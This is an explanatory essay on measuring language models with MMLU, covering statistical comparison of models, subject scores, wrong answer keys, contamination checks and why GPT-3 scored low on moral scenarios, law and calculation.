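A paired test needs results for each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* has them for 71 models and 13,868 MMLU questions. In its ranking, Claude 3 Opus, at 85.04%, is one place above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 84.95%. The difference is about 12 questions, far too few to show that either model is better.

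*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, reports that when models write out their answers, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller advises asking each question several times and averaging the results, without counting the repeats as new questions. GPT-3's scores don't have this problem because they come from letter scoring.

Even careful papers sometimes don't correct for multiple comparisons. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) uses Wilson intervals and paired comparisons, but doesn't adjust for making 273 comparisons. If no two systems differed, about 14 of the intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance.

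In some subjects, even a paired test finds little, because the questions don't separate strong models from weak ones. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analysed MMLU results for 6,544 model entries with item response theory, a method from exams for people. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model, and a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* for each question. Apart from a scaling constant, the probability of a correct answer is

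1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

When *a* is zero, a model's ability does not affect its chance of answering correctly. *a* was zero for 58 of the 100 questions in College Mathematics and 46 of the 100 in Abstract Algebra, but only 5 of the 193 in High School Government and Politics. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) likewise detected no difference between models in Abstract Algebra, though it sorted them into clear groups in High School Macroeconomics. Most entries are open models from a ranking that has since closed, so stronger models might be easier to tell apart on the same questions.

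### When a subject score is worth reporting

About 80% of the benchmark entries in *Measuring what Matters* come with scores for parts of the test, which test designers call subscores. In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) give two reasons for not reporting a subscore: it is too unreliable to believe, or the total score already contains its information. The second reason can apply even when the subscore is precise.

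Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned this into a test. An examinee's true subscore is what they would average over unlimited questions of that kind. One estimate of it starts from the observed subscore *s*, and the other from the total score *x*:

- from the subscore: *s̄* + *α*(*s* − *s̄*)
- from the total: *s̄* + *c*(*x* − *x̄*)

Here *s̄* and *x̄* are averages over all examinees. The reliability *α* is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the subtest, and *c* is a constant that depends on how closely the subscore and the total are related. The subscore is worth reporting only if the estimate based on it has the smaller average squared error.

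Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, describe an imaginary trainee teacher who gets 12 of 30 mathematics questions right, where the average is 19.4. Her total is 75, close to the average of 78.6. Estimating her true mathematics score from the subscore gives 13.1, while estimating it from the total gives 18.3. On this exam, the subscore is the better predictor for mathematics, accounting for 85% of the variance in true scores compared with 76% for the total. The total is the better predictor for reading, social studies and science.

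Useful subscores are uncommon. Of 25 exams in one survey, 16 had none. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions to be useful, and its correlation with the other subscores had to be below about 0.85 after correction for unreliability. Sinharay and colleagues also cut the teachers' exam into short versions with ten questions per subject. Of 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on one version, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on another.

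Each MMLU subject has far more than 20 questions, so how much information its score adds beyond the total score depends mainly on how closely the two are correlated. The table shows roughly how strongly the total must correlate with true accuracy in a subject to be a better guide to it than the subject's own score. The calculation is based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points in models' true accuracies in a subject and an assumed variance of 0.25/*n* from chance, where *n* is the number of questions.

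| Questions | Reliability of the score | Total is the better guide above a correlation of |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (College Chemistry) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 378 (Elementary Mathematics) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 1,534 (Professional Law) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3,153 (all STEM subjects) | 0.99 | 0.996 |

### One main factor

Models' scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated. Factor analysis measures this by looking for a few underlying numbers per model that reproduce its scores on many tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests. The figure was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). These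 shares depend partly on the choice of models. A collection that runs from very weak to very strong models will show a large general factor, because the weak ones do badly on every test.

Paquin and Jain analyzed 1,000 open models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions. Ability in STEM and ability in the other subjects correlated at 0.965, or 0.977 by a second method. Both figures are far above 0.85, the rule-of-thumb limit beyond which a separate subject score adds little, but that rule is based on much shorter tests. With 3,153 questions, the STEM score is reliable enough to add a little information to the overall score. Of the 50 best models overall, 39 were also among the 50 best in STEM. Random sets of 3,153 questions would have kept about 43, so most of the difference between the two top-50 lists comes from using fewer questions.

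On harder questions, the evidence for separate subject abilities is mixed. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers, hardly more than the 3.1% in simulations where models had only one ability. However, the models' rankings changed more between subjects than they did in the simulations, with a median correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.68.

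A model can be much better at one subject than another even when scores in the two subjects are highly correlated across models. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in history, and 20%, 40% and 60% in physics. One factor explains all the differences between the models, yet each is 20 points worse at physics. Much of GPT-3's profile is probably shared with other models in this way, since later models had the same strongest and weakest subject groups. Users could learn from its subject scores where it was likely to be wrong, but much less about how it differed from other models.

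Paquin and Jain found that 83.5% of models had nearly equal STEM and non-STEM ability relative to other models, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations stronger in STEM. Differences between models can be larger in a single subject. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, two models with 70 billion parameters score 29.8% and 63.1%, a gap about 15 times its standard error.

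## Checking for wrong answer keys and questions seen in training

The error bars in the last section account for luck in the choice of questions, but not for errors in the answer key or for questions the model has already seen. Errors in the key usually make a good model look worse than it is, while contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes it look better. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix either problem.

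### The MMLU-Redux audit

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts created a dataset called MMLU-Redux by re-annotating 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total. They searched the web for each question's original source and compared the answer there with MMLU's key, but they used their own judgement even when they found a source. When they found none, they looked for evidence in places such as textbooks and government websites.

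They checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They classified each faulty question by the first check it failed. The table gives the estimated share of each type of error in the whole test and the number per 100 questions in three subjects.

| Type of error | Whole test | Virology | College Chemistry | Professional Law |
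|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33 | 21 | 2 |
| **Any error** | **6.49%** | **57** | **25** | **18** |

(The paper's running text puts wrong keys in Virology at 30%, but its detailed count is 33.)

The 6.49% estimate weights each subject by its number of questions, so it depends heavily on Professional Law, which accounts for about 30% of the estimated flawed questions. The experts read only 100 of that subject's 1,534 questions. Sampling error alone gives the overall estimate a 95% interval of roughly 5.5% to 7.5%.

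Many of the errors look like copying mistakes. In College Chemistry, when a question ran over several lines in the source, part of it sometimes became option A and the real option D disappeared. Other questions lost their correct answer when someone cut five options to four. One Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The Virology key marks sending EU and US army teams to West Africa as the correct way to prevent Ebola outbreaks, and it also gives a wrong definition of a pandemic. In Formal Logic, the key to one question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct but the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

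Other errors are matters of judgement. Professional Law questions often don't name a jurisdiction, which probably explains some of the 11 with several correct answers. To measure agreement, three annotators labelled questions in five subjects that had many errors. Cohen's kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 in Formal Logic, 0.95 in College Chemistry and 0.67 in Virology. Different annotators might therefore not have found errors in exactly 57% of Virology questions.

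Errors are rare in most subjects. The experts found none in nine subjects and only one flawed question in US Foreign Policy, GPT-3's best subject. College Medicine has one wrong key per 100 questions and Elementary Mathematics has two, so wrong keys can't explain the 17-point gap between GPT-3's scores in those subjects.

### What wrong keys do to a profile

Suppose that a share *w* of a subject's keys are wrong, and that a model's true accuracy is *p*. On the questions with correct keys, the model gets credit with probability *p*. On the others, it gets credit only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the option that the key wrongly names. If its mistakes spread evenly over the three incorrect options, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)/3. The expected score is

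(1 − *w*)*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)/3 = *w*/3 + *p*(1 − 4*w*/3).

Subtracting *p* gives the distortion, −(4*w*/3)(*p* − 1/4). It is zero for a model that guesses at random, and its size grows in proportion to how far the model's accuracy is above chance.

| True accuracy | Virology (*w* = 33%) | College Chemistry (*w* = 21%) | Whole test (*w* = 1.42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 43% | 49.5% |
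| 75% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| 100% | 67% | 79% | 98.6% |

GPT-3 scored 26% in College Chemistry, its worst subject. Solving the formula for *p* gives 26.4%, so the 21 wrong keys barely changed the score, and the conclusion that GPT-3 did no better than guessing still holds. In Virology, the same correction raises its score from 46% to about 62%, which would put Virology among its best subjects. The 62% is rough because the correction increases the sampling error from 3.9 points to about 6.9 and ignores the other 24 flawed questions per 100. Even so, the published score is not enough reason to list virology as one of GPT-3's weaknesses.

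Wrong answer keys lower the scores of stronger models more. *Are We Done with MMLU?* compares the scores of ten leading models from 2024 on all Virology questions with their scores on the 43 sound ones. The models scored 55% to 60% on all the questions and 86% to 93% on the sound ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 91% on the sound questions, the formula predicts 62% overall, and its actual score was 60%. These models' profiles would have shown a serious weakness in virology, but most of it came from errors in the answer key.

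The paper also argues that the errors change how models rank, but its evidence for this is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in Virology to first, but it was 16th in a longer list of models, and it shared first place with three others in a list of ten. With 43 questions, one answer is worth 2.3 points, so the gap between 93% and 91% is a single question. Wrong keys can't explain another example, GPT-4's fall in Human Sexuality from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. At 91%, it had missed about 12 of the subject's 131 questions. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound ones, it would still have scored about 86% on those. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way a program read the answers.

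Flawed questions limit even a perfect model to roughly 97% on the whole test, before counting unclear questions. It would lose 1.4 points to wrong keys and about another 1.2 if it chose at random whenever no option was correct or several were (say, two). This limit hardly mattered for GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, but among models that score above 90%, a one-point lead may come from happening to agree with wrong keys.

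### When every model rejects the key

Expert review is slow, and MMLU-Redux left more than 8,000 test questions unchecked. The same researchers tried to automate the work by asking language models to label each question "ok" or "not ok". The best model, Claude 3 Opus, found over 80% of the flawed questions when it was given passages from Wikipedia, but it also wrongly flagged a great many sound questions.

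A simpler method is to look for questions on which good models all agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint on this method, which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on December 1, 2026. They put 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61. In the other two, no option was fully correct or the experts preferred a third one.

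One of the questions is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Their answer is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so 29 were new. Even if the key is right in all six unsettled cases, 91% of the keys the method flagged are wrong. But the 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models disagreed with only 34 of them, so the method would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

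These figures also suggest that many wrong keys remain. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, as it did with the known ones, then finding 63 implies a total of about 158 in the 5,406 questions, nearly twice the 85 already known. This estimate assumes that models catch the errors experts overlooked as easily as those the experts found, and it is too low if the overlooked errors are harder to catch.

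Models don't make their mistakes independently. If they did, their agreement on an answer would be near-conclusive evidence that it was right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on a test with images. When two of them both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of questions. Models that learn from similar text probably pick up the same misconceptions, so they can all agree on a wrong answer.

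How much the models agree therefore matters. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. Most of these questions had correct keys and were just hard. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and six of those questions had a wrong key or more than one correct answer.

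A medical test gives similar results with a looser threshold. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys without seeing how any of the 12 tested models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The audit faulted 59 of the 94 questions that all the models had missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. It also faulted 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. The auditor is a language model too and may share the tested models' misconceptions, so the researchers have released the faulted questions for doctors to check.

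Removing all 125 questions flagged as faulty raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of models with similar abilities by about the same amount. They distort comparisons between subjects more, because the share of wrong keys varies widely by subject.

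### Patterns across strong and weak models

*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) looks for flawed questions by comparing strong models with weak ones. The method needs only a table of which models got which questions right. If the average score is a good measure of ability, better models should do at least as well as weaker ones on each question. A wrong key reverses this pattern, since by the earlier formula a model with a true accuracy of 90% matches the wrong key about 3% of the time, while one at 40% matches it 20% of the time.

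An invented example with six models shows the difference (1 means that the model got credit):

| Model's total score | Question with a correct key | Question with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| **Correlation with total score** | **0.83** | **−0.62** |

This number is the item–total correlation, and a negative value is a reason to inspect the question. Two other statistics measure whether models that get one question right also tend to get another right. These should not be negative either.

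Stanford AI Lab reports that the three statistics were first tried on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in which people had already identified 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The statistics found many more of these than two simpler methods did, but each found different ones, and none found them all. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed.

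The team also used a language model as a first reviewer, giving it the question, the answer key and a few models' replies. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of its objections were correct. This is weak evidence about MMLU, because 93% of the invalid questions in that sample were grading problems, such as a program that accepts "4" but not "$4.00", which can't occur with letter scoring.

The correlation method and the unanimity method can find different errors. When every model misses a question, its column contains only zeros and has no correlation with anything, so a search by correlation skips the cases that Yue and Vance looked for. Some of the 51 errors that unanimity missed may show up as negative correlations, because weaker models sometimes match the wrong key by luck.

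A weak correlation doesn't prove that a question is flawed. Takayama and Shimizu found 58 questions in College Mathematics on which better models did no better, but the experts who checked all 100 questions in that subject for MMLU-Redux objected to only one. Many of the 58 were probably so hard that the models in the sample were guessing.

### Questions seen in training

A model trained on a question and its answer may be able to repeat the answer even if it can't answer new questions on the subject. GPT-3's training ended before September 2020, so its training data can't have included MMLU's own files. But the students collected the questions from public websites, which may have been in that data.

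To check whether GPT-3 had memorised questions in training, Hendrycks and colleagues computed the average log probability that it gave to each subject's questions without their answers. A model tends to give unusually high probability to text it has memorised. If memorisation had produced GPT-3's high scores, accuracy should have been highest in the subjects with the most predictable questions. Instead, predictability and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.43 zero-shot and −0.56 few-shot.

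This is reasonable evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain why GPT-3 did well in US Foreign Policy and badly in College Chemistry. It doesn't rule out contamination that was small or spread evenly across subjects. If GPT-3 had memorised 10% of the questions in every subject, all its scores would have been too high, but the correlation across subjects would have been about the same. Memorising a handful of questions in one subject would also hardly change that subject's average log probability.

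The style of the questions also affects how predictable they are. Moral Scenarios questions all follow the same template, so a model given five of them can predict much of the sixth, yet GPT-3 scored close to chance on them. Subjects like this lower the correlation whether or not the model has memorised questions elsewhere. Because the check leaves out the answers, it would also miss a model that had learned an answer from a differently worded version of the question.

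Later models may have trained on copies of MMLU itself, which has been public since 2020. A more direct check is to give a model a question without its options and ask it to supply them. Some models reply with MMLU's original options, word for word. A model seems unlikely to work out three particular wrong answers from the question alone, so it has almost certainly seen the item before. When the same models get questions from MMLU-CF, a 2025 test rewritten to avoid contamination, they only guess at the options.

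This shows that some models have seen some questions, but not how many points they gained from it. A model may have memorized the options but not the correct letter, or the letter for a question it could have answered anyway. A lower score on the rewritten test than on the old one doesn't measure the gain either, since the new questions could also be harder.

### Matching a wrong key

Wrong answer keys are useful only for distinguishing memorisation from subject knowledge. A model that has memorised a wrong key gets the mark, while one that works out the correct answer loses it. Correctly keyed questions don't reveal this difference because both models choose the same letter.

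MMLU-Redux contains 107 questions with wrong keys, half of them in Virology and College Chemistry. A model that correctly answers 90% of questions with correct keys should match the wrong key on about four of the 107 by mistake. If it matched 30, it would almost certainly have learned the keys. This test works only for strong models, since a model guessing at random would match about 27.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that models may have memorised some flawed questions in Professional Law and Formal Logic. Models generally did worse on flawed questions than on sound ones, but in these two subjects their accuracy was sometimes similar on both, or higher on the flawed ones. However, most of the flawed questions in these subjects (11 of 18 in Professional Law and 9 of 13 in Formal Logic) have several correct options, and the keyed answer can be one of them, so a model can get credit by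 knowing the subject. Only three questions in the two samples have a wrong key, far too few to show memorisation.

A model can also learn a wrong answer without having seen the test. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about texts, such as EU regulations, whose publishers had corrected a serious error. In 57% of their answers, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. When they did give one of the two, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. So if MMLU copied a mistake from a textbook, a model could match the wrong key because it had read the textbook.

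The best questions for detecting contamination are those where the original source is right and someone introduced the error when compiling MMLU, for example where the source gives B but MMLU's key has C. A model can't have learned that error from the source. MMLU-Redux records a question's source where the experts found one, so an evaluator can identify these questions, although there may be only a few dozen.

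## Finding out why a subject scores low

Once an evaluator has ruled out chance and errors in the answer key, a low few-shot score can still have several causes. The model may lack the knowledge or fail to apply it, the question format may be awkward, or the prompt may not suit the model well. The score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, but an evaluator can test each one with a different change to the procedure.

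| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Put the relevant fact or rule in the prompt |
| Failure to apply knowledge | Let the model write out its steps |
| Awkward format | Ask for the same judgement in a simpler form |
| Weak prompting | Use more solved examples, or better-chosen ones |

If one of these changes raises the score a lot, the cause it addresses probably explains part of the low score. The evaluator should make one change at a time, because if a model gets a simpler format and more examples together, nobody can tell which helped.

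*An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) shows how much the prompt alone can matter. GPT-4 was given 100 groups of four statements about fairness, and a group counted as correct only if GPT-4 classified all four statements correctly. It scored 70% with three solved examples in the prompt, 77% with 50 examples chosen at random, and 86% with 50 chosen for their similarity to the question. The 86% may be slightly too high, because the researchers developed their method on the same questions. The model was the same throughout, so an evaluator who stopped at three examples would have blamed it for errors that came partly from the prompt.

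GPT-3 had three weak areas on MMLU: morality, law and calculation. The evidence suggests a different main cause for each.

### Morality: two judgements in one answer

GPT-3 scored 26.0% on Moral Scenarios, one percentage point above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence that language models are bad at predicting what people approve and disapprove of.

Each question in the subject describes two short scenarios and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary US standards. In one question, the first narrator wears a fake moustache to a costume party, and the second waters a neighbour's lawn every week after being paid to do so. Each of the four options gives a verdict on each scenario in order. Option B, for example, is "Wrong, Not wrong", and option D is "Not wrong, Not wrong".

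The answer is D. A model has to judge both scenarios, keep the two verdicts in order, find the option that combines them and give that option's letter. If it makes a mistake at any step, it gets no credit for the question.

The scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), shortly before MMLU. In its Commonsense Morality part, a model judges one scenario at a time as "wrong" or "not wrong", so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the ordinary test set and 66.0% on a harder one.

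These scores can be used to predict how often a model will get both halves of a pair right. If it judges a share *p* of single scenarios correctly and its errors are independent, it should get *p*² of the pairs right. Even if the errors aren't independent, the share of correct pairs can't be lower than 2*p* − 1. A pair fails if either half is wrong, so the most pairs fail when each error falls in a different pair. The share of failed pairs is then 2(1 − *p*), which leaves 2*p* − 1 correct.

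| Single scenarios | GPT-3's accuracy | Pairs, if errors are independent | Pairs, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS test set | 73.3% | 54% | 47% |
| ETHICS hard test set | 66.0% | 44% | 32% |

GPT-3 scored 26.0%, below even the lowest of these predictions. If it had combined two independent judgements without further mistakes, that score would mean it judged single scenarios with 51% accuracy, about what guessing would give.

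The assumption of independence seems reasonable on this dataset. Rodionov and colleagues report that GPT-4 classified 96% of individual fairness statements correctly. If its answers were independent, it would classify all four statements in a group correctly 0.96⁴, or 85%, of the time, and the actual figure was 86%. For statements about duties, the predicted figure is 73% and the actual figure was 76%.

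The long scenarios in ETHICS also make the gap look smaller than it is. About half of the Commonsense Morality scenarios are Reddit posts of up to six paragraphs, while those in the moustache question are one sentence each. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) tested GPT-3 on only the short scenarios. The original version of the largest model scored 85.8%, so it would be expected to score about 74% on pairs.

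The hard test set, however, contains the scenarios on which two small language models did worst, so if Moral Scenarios draws heavily on that set, the lower predictions are the right ones. GPT-3 also received 32 solved examples for the short scenarios, compared with at most five on MMLU. The extra examples may have helped, though perhaps not by teaching GPT-3 ethics, since it still scored 80.3% in tests by Albrecht and colleagues when the examples had random labels.

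The remaining differences between the two tests are the number of examples, the use of words instead of letters, and the use of one scenario at a time instead of two, none of which has much to do with morality.

### Morris's experiments with the format

In 2023, Corey Morris tested the format by splitting each Moral Scenarios question into two, one for each scenario. Accuracy was 37% better on the single scenarios. That figure overstates the effect of the format, because a guess is right half the time on a single scenario and only a quarter of the time on a pair.

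A second experiment avoided this problem. Morris kept both scenarios in the question but had the model reply with a short statement about each one instead of choosing a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single scenarios, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. When Morris brought the lettered options back but had the models judge each scenario first, accuracy fell slightly. Morris tested only two models, on small samples, but the results suggest that the answer options caused most of the difficulty, rather than the need to consider two scenarios.

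This is related to symbol binding, the ability to connect an option with its letter, but Moral Scenarios also requires the model to match each half of an option such as "Not wrong, Wrong" to a scenario. In most subjects, an option has a meaning by itself, such as the name of a blood vessel.

The format also distorts comparisons between models. Among models with 13 billion parameters, Morris found a slight negative correlation between scores on the original questions, which pair two scenarios, and scores on single scenarios. Firefly-Ziya-13B scored below chance on the pairs, but on single scenarios it narrowly beat the model that had done best on the pairs. A similar effect may explain why Chinchilla, the DeepMind model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did worse than Gopher in Moral Scenarios but better in most other subjects.

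One reader replied that small models are bad at multiple choice, and that the problem disappears in larger ones such as GPT-4. Morris agreed about GPT-4. But in a later test, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash still did much worse on pairs of scenarios than on single ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash had largely closed the gap, and a moderate gap reappeared when Morris turned off its written reasoning. So better models can still have trouble with the paired format, and working through the question in steps seems to help.

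### Whether ETHICS measures moral understanding

Even if the format explains the low MMLU score, GPT-3 may not have understood morality, because a high score on ETHICS may not show moral understanding.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the ETHICS benchmark isn't about ethics. Both trained as philosophers, and they relabelled 100 examples from each of the three parts named after moral theories. They disagreed with the official label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and found that a model could answer 18% of the deontology items (about duties) just by knowing what is physically impossible. They didn't relabel Commonsense Morality, so these figures don't apply to it, but their more general objection does. A person or a model can sort descriptions of actions into "wrong" and "not wrong" and still act badly, so the test measures knowledge of common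 opinion at most.

Albrecht and colleagues give a reason to doubt even that. A later version of GPT-3 reached 94.5% on the short scenarios with well-chosen examples, slightly above the 93.7% scored by the crowd workers they tested. But more than half of its mistakes were on scenarios where no worker had disagreed with the label. For instance, it misjudged a narrator who packed "clothes, gifts, and my dog into the suitcase".

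Small changes of wording could also reverse GPT-3's judgments. In one scenario, the narrator drives home despite friends' warnings about being too drunk. GPT-3 got this wrong when the scenario was reworded so that the narrator drove "extremely slowly and carefully" because of the warning. Albrecht and colleagues could also correct errors by rewording, and new human ratings confirmed that the meaning had stayed largely the same. They conclude that GPT-3 responded more to words that tend to go with good or bad behaviour than to the behaviour itself.

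GPT-4 was also sensitive to the wording of the question. On a small sample of short scenarios from the hard set, it scored 95% when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether the action was acceptable and 78% when they asked whether the narrator did the right thing. Part of this drop may be reasonable, since an action can be acceptable without being "the right thing", such as wearing a fake moustache to a party.

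GPT-3 could therefore tell most of the clearly wrong actions from harmless ones when they were described in ordinary words, although its 26% on MMLU's Moral Scenarios task did not reflect this. This result doesn't show how it would have judged disguised or unfamiliar cases, and Moral Scenarios would be a poor test of that even in a better format.

### Law: training on more legal text

GPT-3 scored 34.5% on Professional Law. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether more legal text would help by adding 1.6 million case summaries to the training of RoBERTa, an older model, but its score rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%. They concluded that more text on a subject can help but may not be enough. They were also unsure whether larger models would solve the problem, partly because a model ten times as large needs about five times as much training text, and people write much less about specialised subjects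 than about everyday ones.

The experiment says little about why GPT-3 did badly. The version of RoBERTa that they used has 125 million parameters, so GPT-3 is 1,400 times as large, and a model that small may be unable to use legal knowledge however much of it the training text contains. The gain from the case summaries is also uncertain. It comes to about 50 of the 1,534 questions, or 1.9 standard errors if the two scores came from separate tests, which is just short of the usual threshold. (A paired comparison could be more precise.)

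The kind of text may also matter. A case summary describes what a court decided, while a bar exam question requires applying a rule to invented events. RoBERTa could have learned a good deal of law from the summaries without getting better at applying it. A clearer test would put the relevant rule in the prompt. If the score then rose sharply, the model had lacked the rule. If it barely changed, the model more likely had trouble applying it.

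Later results on the bar exam suggest that a general model can learn the material without a special legal curriculum. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers, without being trained specifically for the exam. The researcher Eric Martínez disputed the ranking in 2024 because it compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile among July candidates. Among people who had passed, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

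GPT-4 passes even by the lower estimates, so doubting that general training could teach a model law now looks too pessimistic. The estimates don't show which change caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in its training data and later refinement as well as its size.

GPT-4 compared worst with people on the bar exam's essays, where a candidate has to find the legal issue, state the rule and apply it without any options to choose from. MMLU's Professional Law questions resemble only the multiple-choice half of the exam, so a model can score high in the subject and still be much weaker at legal writing.

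### Calculation: knowing a rule and applying it

For mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge (knowing about a rule) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to use it). Their example is the order of operations, the convention for which part of a calculation to do first. GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence about it by listing parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction, but it completed (1 + 1) × 2 = with 3 instead of 4.

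The correct answer is 4. GPT-3 answered 3, which would be right without the parentheses (1 + 1 × 2 = 3). It apparently stated the rule but did not apply its first item, parentheses.

Two completions can serve as an illustration but are too few for a measurement. GPT-3 may have recited the list only because the phrase is common on the web. It also had to answer the problem immediately, so its wrong answer could mean either that it hadn't learned the procedure or that it couldn't carry out the steps without writing them down. MMLU's letter scoring has the same limitation, since it takes a single token as the answer to a problem that may need five steps.

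With newer models, evaluators can separate the two explanations. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares this with immediate answers for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Writing out the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic problems from 0% to 66% and Qwen's from 2% to 89%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models had learned the procedure but could almost never carry it out within a single token.

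Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went further and separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They gave models grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and from a version of it with larger numbers. In three of the conditions below, the model first wrote a short computer program to solve the problem. The program shows whether the model had found the right method. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

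| How the model reached its answer | GSM8K | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Wrote a program, then answered immediately | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Wrote a program, then worked through it in writing | 78.7% | 32.4% |
| Wrote a program, which a computer then ran | 80.3% | 57.9% |

Writing a plan hardly helped the model if it then had to answer immediately. On the problems with larger numbers, 57.9% of its programs gave the right answer when a computer ran them, so it had a correct method for at least that many. But it could state the result of its own program only 5.5% of the time. The gap between these figures quantifies the distinction between knowing and applying that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

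It is less certain that GPT-3 was in the same position. Llama 3.1 8B is a much later model, and GPT-3 may also have lacked some of the methods. We can't tell from its low mathematics scores in 2020, because the test procedure didn't let it write out calculations before answering.

### Which subjects gain from written reasoning

If single-token answers lower models' scores mainly on calculation, written reasoning should help a lot in some MMLU subjects and hardly at all in others. Sprague and colleagues tested this with 14 models, without giving them solved examples. For each of two Llama models, they list the three subjects in which reasoning removed the largest share of errors.

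| Model | Subject | Immediate answer | With reasoning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Elementary Mathematics | 46.8% | 88.4% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | High School Mathematics | 39.6% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Miscellaneous | 83.9% | 89.9% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Elementary Mathematics | 82.3% | 94.7% | 70% |
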